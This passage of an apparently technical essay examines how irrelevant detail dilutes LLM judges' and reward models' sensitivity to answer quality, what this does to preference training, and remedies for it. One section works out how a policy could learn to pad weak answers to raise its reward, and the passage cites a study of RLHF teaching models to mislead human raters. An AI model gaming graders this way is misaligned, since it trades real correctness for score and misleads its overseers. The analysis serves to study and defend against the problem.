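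These experiments show that changing the activations in this way is enough to change a score. Xu and colleagues don't claim that cues affect judges only in this way, and they didn't measure whether a cue made good and bad answers harder to distinguish. As suits a study of directional bias, they estimated the directions from cases where the cue had moved the score strongly in the expected direction, and chose steering strengths that largely preserved the ranking of the answers.

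A simplified equation shows why this kind of steering says little about dilution. Treat the score as w · h, where h is the list of activations and w is the weight that each one has in the score. Steering adds a fixed amount, αv, to the activations:

new score = w · h + α(w · v)

The last term is the same for a good answer and a bad one, so both scores move equally and the spread doesn't change. In real judges, later layers can transform the added amount differently for different answers, so the spread can change. But dilution requires the spread to shrink, and a study would have to look for that directly.

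Such a study could use all four versions of each test item. The researcher would measure the distance between a judge's activations for the good and bad answers at one layer, along the direction that best predicts the difference in their scores, and check whether irrelevant detail reduces that distance. The researcher would then restore the original distance while leaving the detail in the text. If the difference in scores also recovered, the judge must have lost at least part of the evidence's effect by that layer. If the distance had not shrunk, the dilution would have to arise later, when the judge turns its activations into a score.

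## What dilution does to preference training

Developers train language models on judges' verdicts and reward models' scores, so a grader that gives good evidence too little weight could change what those language models learn. Nobody appears to have trained a model with a grader known to show dilution. Researchers can still calculate what effect to expect, and they have tested some of the assumptions behind that calculation, such as whether models write more when they are unsure.

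Suppose irrelevant detail gives a judge a dilution index of 0.4, so the gap between its scores for good and bad answers shrinks by 40%. All figures for this hypothetical judge are derived, not measured in an experiment.

### Preference labels

The Bradley–Terry formula applies the logistic function to the difference between two rewards, so a difference of 2 gives an 88% chance that people prefer the better answer. Dilution reduces the difference to 1.2, which lowers that chance to 77%. The share of labels that favor the worse answer nearly doubles, from 12% to 23%.

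The effect on the training data depends on how the developer produces the labels. If the developer samples each label with these probabilities, 1,000 pairs will contain about 231 wrong labels instead of 119. Collecting several labels for each pair and taking the majority reduces the errors but costs more. A majority vote of three labels is right 96% of the time when the difference is 2, but it takes nine labels to reach that accuracy when the difference is 1.2.

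A reward model trained on sampled labels would also learn the smaller difference. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, give the standard training loss for one pair as

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If 77% of the labels favor the better answer, the average loss is lowest when the rewards differ by 1.2.

Another method is to have the judge score both answers and record only which one scored higher. Scores of 8 and 3 produce the same label as diluted scores of 7 and 4, so the shrinkage doesn't affect the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) criticizes preference data for ignoring the size of the difference between two answers, but here the omission is useful. This method helps less if the scores are noisy. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 and dilution narrows a 2-point gap to 1.2 points, the share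 of correct rankings falls from 92% to 80%.

Rounding scores to whole numbers loses more information. Suppose dilution pulls every score from 1 to 10 40% of the way toward the midpoint of 5.5, and the judge rounds the result. A 7 becomes 6.4 and a 6 becomes 5.8, so both round to 6. Only six of the ten scores remain distinct, and four of the nine pairs of neighboring scores tie.

Dropping tied pairs removes some of the closest comparisons from the data, while breaking ties at random makes half of those labels wrong. The developer can also train the reward model to give tied answers equal rewards. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* does this deliberately, by pairing two answers with a question neither addresses. But when dilution has caused the tie, the same training would teach the reward model to ignore a real difference in quality.

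### When dilution affects every answer equally

Dilution is uniform if it shrinks the scores of all answers to a question by the same proportion. This could happen if the irrelevant detail is in the question. Uniform dilution doesn't change the ranking of the answers, and some training methods cancel the shrinkage completely.

One such method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each:

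advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Suppose four answers score 9, 7, 5 and 3. Their advantages are about 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. After dilution, the scores are 7.6, 6.4, 5.2 and 4, but the advantages are the same. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that these advantages don't change when a developer multiplies all the rewards in a group by the same positive number or adds a constant to them.

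The division scales up noise along with real differences, though. Suppose the true scores in a group have a variance of 4 and random noise adds 1, so noise makes up 20% of the total. Dilution of 0.4 multiplies the true variance by 0.6², or 0.36, which reduces it to 1.44. If the noise stays the same, it now makes up 41% of the total, and dividing by the standard deviation restores the scores to their usual scale without changing that share. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum for the noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. With 36% of the variance, that minimum would be about 2.8 times as high, if nothing else changed.

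Small groups and coarse scores make the problem worse. In a group of two answers, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026). A lead of 0.1 points then counts as much as a lead of 5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* gives a similar case with eight answers. If seven tie and the eighth scores one step higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. If all the scores tie, the group has no variance and provides no useful signal, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) explains. In the rounding example, this would happen to a group with scores of 7, 7, 6 and 6, which would all become 6.

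Developers can leave out the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares several related methods and finds that only GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward model, both with and without the division. Leaving it out raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of instruction following, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative-writing test. The division made little difference on mathematics problems, where rewards only marked answers right or wrong. They conclude that it helps when rewards are reliable and does harm when rewards are noisy and close together. Dilution would push rewards toward the noisy, closely spaced case.

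### Slower learning

Without the division, diluted rewards produce smaller updates. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how this affects training. Their central quantity is reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model places the answers that the policy is likely to write. They proved that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount has a lower limit, which grows as the average reward variance shrinks:

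minimum time ∝ (reward variance)^(−1/3)

At a dilution index of 0.4, the variance falls to 36% of its original value and this lower limit rises by about 41%. The actual slowdown could be larger or smaller, because the formula gives only a minimum and leaves out other factors.

The same work proves that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward models. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences to define the correct ranking. Five of the reward models ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. A sixth made no ranking errors but had a much lower reward variance (0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others), and it improved the policy significantly more slowly than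 less accurate models did.

After one pass through the training questions, the policy's improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and overall accuracy correlated more strongly than either alone, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow, so they would probably differ for another set of models.

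In the experiment, ArmoRM's rewards were multiplied by 0.001 for half of the questions. This resembles a dataset in which half of the users include irrelevant details, although the shrinkage is far greater than 40%. Every reward model was also put on a common scale, but a single scale for the whole dataset can't restore the differences between rewards on the questions where they were shrunk.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch has the same limitation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* defines a question's weight as the sum of its squared advantages, which under this method is proportional to the question's reward variance. A question with dilution of 0.4 would get 36% of the weight of an otherwise identical question with no dilution. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation would give both questions equal weight, but would amplify the noise in the diluted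 one.

Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that multiplying all rewards by a constant to increase a small reward variance did not change the pattern of results. They point out that scaling the rewards also scales the noise.

### An incentive to pad weak answers

Dilution is uneven if some answers contain irrelevant material and others don't. This is a more serious problem, because it can change which answer scores higher. Suppose padding an answer pulls its score 40% of the way toward 5.5:

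padded score = 5.5 + 0.6 × (plain score − 5.5)

Padding raises a bad answer's score from 3 to 4 and lowers a good answer's score from 8 to 7. A policy that could identify its bad answers could therefore gain a point on each by padding it.

The policy can be uncertain about this. The table shows the average score if right answers score 8 and wrong answers score 3.

| Chance of being right | Average score, plain | Average score, padded | Effect of padding |
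|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 4.3 | +0.8 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 4.9 | +0.4 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 6.7 | −0.8 |

Padding reduces the penalty for a wrong answer but also lowers the score for a right one. It raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is below 50%.

Training could produce this habit without any calculation by the policy. Suppose all four answers to a hard question are wrong, and two of them are padded. The padded answers score 4 and the plain ones 3, so GRPO gives them advantages of 0.87 and −0.87. The scores differ only because of the padding, so the policy can learn nothing else from this question. On an easy question where all four answers are right, the plain answers get the positive advantage. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, correctness matters more than padding. For example, if a plain right answer scores 8, a padded right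 answer 7, a padded wrong answer 4 and a plain wrong answer 3, their advantages are 1.05, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.05.

Preference training still strongly rewards a policy for learning the right answer when it can, because replacing a plain wrong answer with a plain right one gains 5 points, while padding the wrong answer gains 1. But once the policy pads its wrong answers, switching to a plain right answer gains 4 points, and if it also pads its right answers to hard questions, the gain falls to 3. The incentive to improve would therefore weaken on the questions where the policy makes the most mistakes.

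These results depend on the midpoint, which need not be the middle of the scale. A judge that gives most answers a 7 or 8 might move the scores of padded answers toward 7.5. Padding would then raise the expected score of any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right, and a policy might learn to pad almost all its answers.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with perfect rankings is always optimal for picking the best of several answers, however small its reward variance. Uniform dilution therefore does not harm this selection unless it creates ties or lets noise change the order.

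Uneven dilution can directly change which answer is chosen. With a midpoint of 5.5, a padded answer worth 7 scores 6.4 and loses to a plain answer worth 6.5, which is half a point worse. A padded answer worth 9 scores 7.6 and could lose to a plain one worth 7.7, which is 1.3 points worse. Generating more candidates may not help, because the best of a larger set tends to be further above the midpoint, where padding lowers the score most. Padding raises the scores of weak candidates, so a padded answer worth 3 scores 4 and beats a plain one worth 3.9.

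The same errors would reverse preference labels, including those that record only the winner. They could also affect developers who fine-tune a model on answers that a judge rated highly. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* tested a related case by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 10, 30 or 50 answers. Some sets contained clean answers, and others contained answers that GPT-4o had rated highly despite an added bias feature. GPT-4o scored the models trained on clean answers higher (8.83 to 8.86, compared with 8.26 to 8.46), but JudgeLM, a smaller model trained to judge, scored the models trained on the altered answers higher at all three set sizes. The altered sets mixed several kinds of bias feature, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of padding.

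### Whether models write more when unsure

Several studies suggest that models already write more when they are unsure, which would make the incentive to pad weak answers easier to learn. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) found that all four models it examined were more uncertain when their answers were longer. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), false answers tended to be longer and more variable in length, and simple length statistics often detected them as well as more sophisticated methods did. *MolecularIQ* (2026) reports that, across its ten best models, failed responses to chemistry problems were longer than correct ones.

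*U-Space* (2026) found that the median length of three models' reasoning on four benchmarks was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long before wrong answers as before right ones, although the two distributions overlapped substantially.

Other results conflict with these. On the difficult Korean questions in *KAIO* (2025), most models showed no detectable difference in length between right and wrong answers. GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens when it was right and 5,532 when it was wrong, and Qwen3-32B also wrote more when it was right.

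Wrong answers may also be longer for reasons other than uncertainty. Hard questions can require more work, and a long answer has more room for mistakes. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that models were more accurate early in an answer than later. Accuracy fell with length even among answers whose earlier parts were equally correct.

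These studies make it plausible that uncertain models pad their answers, but they don't establish it. They measured length rather than irrelevant material, and a judge may never see the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Still, the incentive to pad doesn't strictly require an existing habit. Training only needs both padded and plain answers to compare, and a policy that can behave differently on hard and easy questions.

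### Whether annotators miss errors

A reward model could also learn to undervalue correctness from people who overlook mistakes in confident or elaborate answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt that could have warned a reader.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and in either complex or simple language. Paid annotators then marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The annotators missed factual errors in general and missed more of them in assertive answers, so confident wording seems to hide errors. Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors the annotators reported.

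Length has a less consistent effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct after reading its explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people whether a model's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions were correct. Seven of the answers had a wrong conclusion after sound reasoning. The table shows the estimated share of answers that people accepted as correct.

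| Length of answer | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 75% | −4 points |
| Medium | 81% | 46% | 35 points |
| Long | 80% | 69% | 10 points |

The difference shrinks by about 70% from medium to long answers, which looks like strong dilution. But people could not distinguish short correct answers from short incorrect ones at all, so extra text doesn't always make judgment worse. The estimates are also very uncertain, and each question was answered at only one length, so some of the differences may come from the questions.

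*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on a reward model made a language model's mistakes harder to spot. People's error rate when checking its answers about a story rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found serious problems with the experiment. The reward model never saw the story, and the language model saw such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. After the critics fixed these problems and switched to a newer model in one of the settings, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human raters, but the problems they found make the original result weak evidence about ordinary preference training.

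Annotators who overlook errors would create a slightly different incentive from the imaginary judge. They would overrate assertive wrong answers, but right answers have no errors to overlook, so the spread in ratings would shrink mainly because bad answers scored higher. Training on these ratings would reward a policy for embellishing its weak answers, but not for keeping its strong ones plain.

### Telling dilution from length bias

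Length bias also encourages padding, but it rewards padding in every answer. The table compares its effect with two others, using a bad answer worth 3 and a good one worth 8.

| Effect of padding on the judge | Bad answer | Good answer | What the policy should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length bias of one point | 3 → 4 | 8 → 9 | Pad everything |
| Dilution of 0.4 | 3 → 4 | 8 → 7 | Pad weak answers and keep strong ones plain |
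| Penalty of one point | 3 → 2 | 8 → 7 | Pad nothing |

To distinguish length bias from dilution, a researcher could sort questions by how often the policy answers them correctly before training, then track how much irrelevant material its answers contain during training. Length bias should increase padding on both easy and hard questions, while dilution should increase it only on hard questions and reduce it on easy ones.

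Total length is a poor measure for this test because useful reasoning also makes answers longer, so separate raters should mark the irrelevant sentences. The researcher would also need to train a second policy on the same questions, with a reward that depends only on correctness. If that policy also started padding its answers to hard questions, the judge's dilution would not be the cause.

A high midpoint could still make dilution look like length bias, since dilution toward 7.5 would reward padding on all but the easiest questions. The researcher should also have the judge score very good answers with and without padding. Length bias would raise their scores if they weren't already at the top of the scale, and dilution would lower them.

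*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* covers the good-answer half of this comparison. Making good answers more verbose lowered GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 8.78, which is evidence against a length bias in that judge with that prompt. If dilution toward 5.5 caused the whole drop, the index would be only about 0.09. A small penalty for wordiness would produce the same drop, and distinguishing the two explanations would require scoring padded bad answers.

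## Reducing the effect

Psychologists and audit researchers have tried several ways of reducing dilution in people, with mixed success. Nobody appears to have measured whether any remedy reduces it in language model judges or reward models. The evidence on these systems comes from tests of directional bias, general accuracy and medical diagnosis, so a developer who adopts a remedy still has to test whether it reduces dilution.

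### What helped people

Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, ran three experiments with 259 participants in total. Telling participants to distinguish relevant from irrelevant information did not reduce dilution. The effect disappeared only when they removed the irrelevant items before judging. Kemmelmeier takes this as evidence that dilution depends on how people perceive the whole description, not on an assumption that every remark is relevant.

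Another experiment from 2004 compared five ways of approaching the task, and only considering the opposite conclusion eliminated dilution. Of the other four groups, one tried to be unbiased and one expected to explain their judgment to others. The remaining two had a reason to care about the judgment, because it involved either their values or the impression they would make. The researchers suggest that considering the opposite gives people a second reference point, at the other end of the scale, for correcting their judgment.

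However, the difference between people who saw irrelevant details and people who saw only the useful evidence might disappear because the first group became more confident or because the second became less confident. Considering the opposite could plausibly do either, but only an increase in the first group's confidence would be an improvement.

In *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017), auditors judged the risk of fraud after reading useful evidence, then again after reading irrelevant evidence. The irrelevant evidence changed their judgments less when they used frequencies (such as 5 clients in 100) instead of probabilities, mainly when that evidence favored the client, but some dilution remained. The proposed reason is that frequencies make the calculation easier, which leaves more working memory for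 identifying what to ignore.

That explanation fits poorly with an earlier finding, reviewed by Eilifsen and colleagues, that time pressure reduced dilution. Hurried auditors should have less spare mental capacity, although they may also have skipped the irrelevant material. Eilifsen and colleagues also review evidence that audit managers and partners were less prone to dilution than less experienced staff. Accountability did not affect dilution among auditors in two studies, but it made dilution worse among the students Tetlock and Boettger tested.

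### Telling a judge what to ignore

The easiest way to reduce the effect in a prompted judge is to add an instruction to ignore anything that doesn't bear on the criterion. This could work if the judge can identify irrelevant details but treats them as meant to be used.

In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues found that telling Llama-3.1-70B to avoid specific biases had little effect on its accuracy. Accuracy rose from 56.2% to 57.6% when the wrong answer was much longer, and from 65.6% to 66.4% when a note claimed that most people preferred the wrong answer. It fell from 86.1% to 85.6% when the answers differed in emotional tone.

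Stronger models may follow such warnings better. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better when Yin and colleagues warned it about fabricated citations, although it may simply have started to penalize them.

A judge instructed to ignore irrelevant details can therefore still use a detail that it misclassifies as evidence. The instruction can also make the judge too strict about anything that looks like an aside, so that it may discard a qualification that matters or take points off a correct answer for containing an aside. Naming one kind of material, such as anecdotes, helps little with other kinds.

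### Removing irrelevant material first

A more expensive option uses two calls. In the first, a language model copies out the parts of the question and answer that are relevant to the criterion. In the second, the judge sees only those parts. This is the closest equivalent to what worked for Kemmelmeier's participants. Asking the judge to list the irrelevant sentences while leaving them in its prompt would be closer to the sorting that didn't help.

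The first model should process each answer separately and copy sentences word for word. If it summarizes instead, it may correct an error in a bad answer or make a good one less precise. Its input also shouldn't indicate which answer is supposed to be better.

The main danger of filtering out irrelevant details is that the filter will also delete something important. Suppose a good answer scores 8 and a bad one 3, and irrelevant details change these scores to 7 and 4. A perfect filter would raise the gap from 3 points back to 5. If the filter also removes the error from one bad answer in ten, and those answers then score 8, the average score for bad answers is 3.5 and the average gap is 4.5. The filter would still be an improvement on average, but the judge could not identify the bad answer in a tenth of the pairs. If the filter removed the error from 40% of bad answers, the average gap would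 be 3 points, the same as without the filter.

The nearest published evidence comes from medicine. Feng and colleagues built a system that organizes incoming facts, has the model propose diagnoses and cite evidence for them, and checks that evidence before the model can submit a diagnosis. It raised accuracy by 12.0 to 51.1 percentage points across five models. The system also uses a reference collection of contrasting diagnoses and prevents the model from answering too soon. Delay may account for much of the gain, since in a separate test, merely postponing premature diagnoses until the evidence was sufficient raised accuracy in those cases by 29.6 to 48.4 points. These results support checking evidence before a decision, but they don't show what filtering alone would achieve.

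Filtering could also work with a reward model, which would score the shortened answer. This would remove the policy's incentive to pad weak answers during training. Padding would not lower the reward, however, so a developer who wants concise answers would need to add a separate penalty for irrelevant text.

### Scoring separate criteria

Some judges score correctness, clarity and relevance separately. An irrelevant paragraph should then lower the relevance score without changing the correctness score, but this isn't guaranteed, because the judge still reads the paragraph while scoring correctness.

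More elaborate criteria haven't reliably improved grading. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared five grading methods on essays, biology answers and attempts to elicit harmful output. Putting a single rubric in the prompt reduced the average distance from the correct grade by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Breaking the task into smaller criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods.

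A good rubric can be very effective when the task has clear rules. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested a small judge, Qwen3-4B, on RewardBench. The table gives its accuracy with a plain prompt, with a rubric, and with reasoning before the answer.

| Type of comparison | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
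| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning problems | 77.1% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

The rubric required 1.2 to 1.3 times as much computation as the plain prompt, and reasoning required 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The safety rubrics described what a proper refusal contains and when a refusal is unnecessary, which probably explains their success on safety.

Combining separate scores can shrink the gap between a good answer and a bad one. Suppose a correct and an incorrect answer score 9 and 3 for correctness, but both score 7 on four other criteria. Their averages are 7.4 and 6.2, so the gap shrinks from 6 points to 1.2. This happens whether or not the answers contain irrelevant details, so it isn't dilution, but random variation in the scores will reverse the ranking more often. If only correctness matters, the developer should use that score alone.

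### More reasoning

Reasoning lets a judge work out what each detail implies before scoring. It removed most of the effect of irrelevant text when models judged whether a medical case was complete. Jayarao and colleagues also found that reasoning helped when they added a remark about one assistant, such as that it volunteered at an animal shelter. Qwen3-4B's consistency rose from 89.2% without reasoning to 93.8% with it.

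Some of that gain may come from steadier verdicts in general, because consistency also rose from 83.4% to 91.3% when only the order of the answers changed. Consistency doesn't show whether the remark made the judge less sensitive to quality.

The benefit varies between models. Soumik compared judges' verdicts with human preferences on 400 pairs of answers. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 7.3 percentage points. A strategy that also used a rubric and judged each pair in both orders raised it by 11.5 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement by 7.5 points. Gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and not statistically significant.

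The combined strategy doubles the number of calls and declares a tie whenever the two orders disagree, so some of its gain may come from matching people's ties. This rule could be harmful for a judge with dilution, because it would turn many weak but correct preferences into ties.

In Feng and colleagues' medical study, reasoning made models more likely to give a diagnosis before they had enough evidence. Across seven models, the rate of premature diagnosis ranged from 24.6% to 99.1% without reasoning and from 94.1% to 99.7% with it. Accuracy fell in six of the seven models, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fell from 70.5% to 28.5%.

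Responding before the evidence arrives may not be a problem in ordinary grading, because the judge sees a complete answer. It matters more for judges that check another system's steps as they happen. In both settings, long reasoning can also give a judge more chances to find meaning in an irrelevant detail, as some students did with Robert's tennis. Developers should measure dilution at each reasoning level instead of assuming that more reasoning is better.

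A separate model can do some of a judge's reasoning. Yang, Bao and colleagues trained a bias detector that reads the judge's verdict, writes an analysis and, if the verdict seems biased, sends it back for the judge to reconsider. With an 8-billion-parameter detector, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on pairs where the wrong answer was much longer rose from 56.2% to 94.0%. The gains were much smaller on tests of the same bias from two existing benchmarks, where average accuracy across eight judges rose from 68.1% to 69.1% on LLMBar and from 70.5% to 72.6% on JudgeBench. A larger detector raised these averages to 79.2% and 77.3%.

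The same researchers also trained a detector only on labels that marked verdicts as biased or unbiased. It did well on the original test but scored zero on a new set in which the longer answer was always correct, because it had learned the opposite bias, against longer answers. The detector trained on written analyses remained accurate on the new set.

A prompt could also make a judge argue for the opposite score before it decides, as the participants did when they considered the opposite conclusion. This might expose weak reasons for a middling score. But it might also produce bad objections to good answers and excuses for bad ones, which would push all scores toward the middle.

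### Upgraded, degraded and neutral answers

Remedies for reward models mostly change the training. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* proposes a method called Crome, which adds new pairs of answers to an ordinary set of preferences:

1. A language model lists the qualities that should determine the reward for a question, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites weaker answers to improve one of these qualities and stronger answers to worsen one. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the label favors the better version.
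3. It takes pairs of original or rewritten answers and attaches each pair to an unrelated question. These neutral pairs carry the label "tie", because neither answer addresses the new question.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and the developer keeps those on which it is uncertain or wrong.

The original, upgraded and degraded pairs use the standard training loss. A neutral pair uses

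tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two rewards. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. This discourages the model from preferring one answer for its length or style when neither is of any use.

The researchers tested Crome with several base models. It raised the average RewardBench accuracy of a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Gemma-2-9B from 79.1% to 85.5%. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 84.1% on safety questions and from 58.9% to 65.8% on difficult chat, but fell from 97.3% to 96.3% on ordinary chat. An earlier augmentation method did better than Crome on difficult chat, at 69.2%.

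When the reward model compared two answers directly, Crome was also more accurate than that earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of edit in reWordBench, including added irrelevant text. But its accuracy there was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with a 21.5% drop for the earlier method. Neutral pairs attached to unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. The best results on reWordBench came from neutral pairs in which a language model rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its original style.

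The upgraded and degraded pairs should make a reward model more sensitive to real differences in quality, but they don't require it to stay equally sensitive when both answers contain the same irrelevant detail. The neutral pairs could even cause dilution. They train the model to give similar rewards when answers are off topic, and it might generalize this to answers that are only partly off topic. The existing results can't rule this out, because they report accuracy and not the spread of rewards.

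### Separating the features behind a reward

Yang and colleagues introduced CausalRM in their work on factored representations. It uses ordinary preference data but changes the model. A reward model normally computes a list of numbers that represents the question and answer, then converts it into a reward. CausalRM splits this list into a causal part, which should contain what determines people's preferences, and a noncausal part, which should contain everything else.

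Only the causal part feeds into the reward. During training, a second component learns to predict people's preferences from the noncausal part, and the model learns to make that prediction fail. A third component reconstructs the original list from both parts, so the model can't discard information. A further penalty discourages the causal part from keeping more information than it needs.

CausalRM's gains in accuracy were modest but fairly broad. On mathematics, average accuracy rose from 67.9% to 70.1% on familiar kinds of question and from 83.0% to 85.6% on unfamiliar ones. On dialogue, it rose from 70.6% to 72.3% on familiar kinds and from 59.7% to 62.3% on unfamiliar ones. Accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Even so, a policy trained with CausalRM solved 56.1% of the MATH problems, compared with 50.1% for a policy trained with an ordinary reward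 model.

Yang and colleagues also tested a useless feature in the dialogue data by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones during training. At test time, they added it to both kinds of answer with a probability of 30%. The ordinary reward model's average accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

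This is good evidence that CausalRM relies less on a misleading phrase. It leaves open whether irrelevant text can weaken the causal part itself. If z is the causal part and w holds the weights that turn it into a reward, the spread when both answers contain a detail is

spread = w · (z(good answer with detail) − z(bad answer with detail))

The model computes z from the whole text, so a detail can bring the two values of z closer together even if the reward doesn't depend directly on the noncausal part. Less accurate labels for padded answers could have the same effect.

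### Training on attractive wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues proposed bias-aware training alongside JudgeBiasBench. They start with a question, a better answer and a worse one. For biases in the answer itself, GPT-4o writes another answer that is plausible but subtly wrong and emphasizes a feature such as length or citations. GPT-4o then checks that the original better answer is still better, and the researchers discard any example that fails.

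A reward model learns to score the better answer above both kinds of wrong answer:

loss = −log [e^(s(better)/τ) ÷ (e^(s(better)/τ) + e^(s(worse)/τ) + Σ e^(s(biased)/τ))]

Here, s is the score, τ is a constant that controls how much small differences matter, and the sum covers all the new wrong answers. For judges that write out their reasoning, the researchers first train them on 100 examples of GPT-4o's reasoning for each bias. They then use reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a penalty of 0.5 for a badly formatted one.

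The table compares reward models trained on ordinary pairs with those that had bias-aware training. JudgeBench contains difficult comparisons with objectively correct answers.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts reversed by a bias | 33.3% → 12.2% | 31.2% → 9.3% |
| Accuracy on original pairs | 77.0% → 75.5% | 79.8% → 77.2% |
| RewardBench | 89.9% → 90.6% | 89.4% → 89.9% |
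| JudgeBench | 60.9% → 58.3% | 60.6% → 56.6% |
| RM-Bench | 69.8% → 71.3% | 67.3% → 70.1% |

Training on too many bias-aware pairs does harm. For a judge that reasons in writing, using one bias-aware pair for every four ordinary pairs reduced the share of reversed verdicts from 20.7% to 10.8%. Using equal numbers of each did not reduce it further (11.9%), and agreement with the labels on RMB, another benchmark, fell to 53.2%, compared with 61.6% without any bias-aware pairs.

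The model can also reduce its loss on the training data by penalizing citations instead of detecting errors. Suppose the better answer scores 2, the ordinary wrong answer scores 0, and the biased wrong answer, which has citations, scores 1. With τ set to 1, the loss is 0.41. Lowering the biased answer's score to 0 reduces the loss to 0.24, even if the model has only learned to subtract a point for citations. Adding citations to some of the better answers would make this shortcut less useful.

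### Why removing a bias can leave dilution

Adding a directional bias to the earlier formula for padded answers separates the two problems:

score = 5.5 + k × (quality − 5.5) + b

Here quality is the score without the irrelevant detail. A k below 1 means dilution, and a nonzero b means a directional bias.

The table uses a good answer worth 8, a bad answer worth 3, and a detail with k = 0.6 and b = 1. The first row shows the scores before any remedy. In the second row, training has removed the directional bias. In the third, it has replaced the bias with a one-point penalty.

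| Judge | Good answer plain, bad answer with detail | Both answers with detail |
|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 8 and 5, a gap of 3 | 8 and 5, a gap of 3 |
| Bias removed | 8 and 4, a gap of 4 | 7 and 4, a gap of 3 |
| Bias reversed | 8 and 3, a gap of 5 | 6 and 3, a gap of 3 |

A benchmark that adds the detail only to the bad answer would show steady improvement. The judge with the reversed bias would appear fully recovered, because its gap of 5 matches the gap without any details. But when both answers contain the detail, none of the judges has regained any of its lost sensitivity. Steering a model's activations by a fixed amount has the same limitation.

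Training to reduce dilution would have to change k. A developer could add the same irrelevant detail to both answers in a pair and train the reward model to keep the difference between their scores the same as it was without the detail. The target difference should come from a frozen copy of the original model, because otherwise the new model could meet the requirement by shrinking the difference both with and without the detail.

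### An acceptance test

Before trying a remedy, the tester should set requirements for sensitivity to quality, use of relevant information and general accuracy. Suppose a judge has a spread of 5.0 points on plain answers and 3.0 on answers with irrelevant details. The tester might require the new judge to have a spread of at least 4.5 on answers with irrelevant details, which is 90% of the original judge's spread on plain answers.

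The tester must use new questions and irrelevant details that nobody used to design or train the remedy, preferably written by someone new. Some details should appear in the user's question and some in the answers. The tester should also check whether the average score shifts, because a remedy could restore the spread of scores but take a point off every answer that contains an aside.

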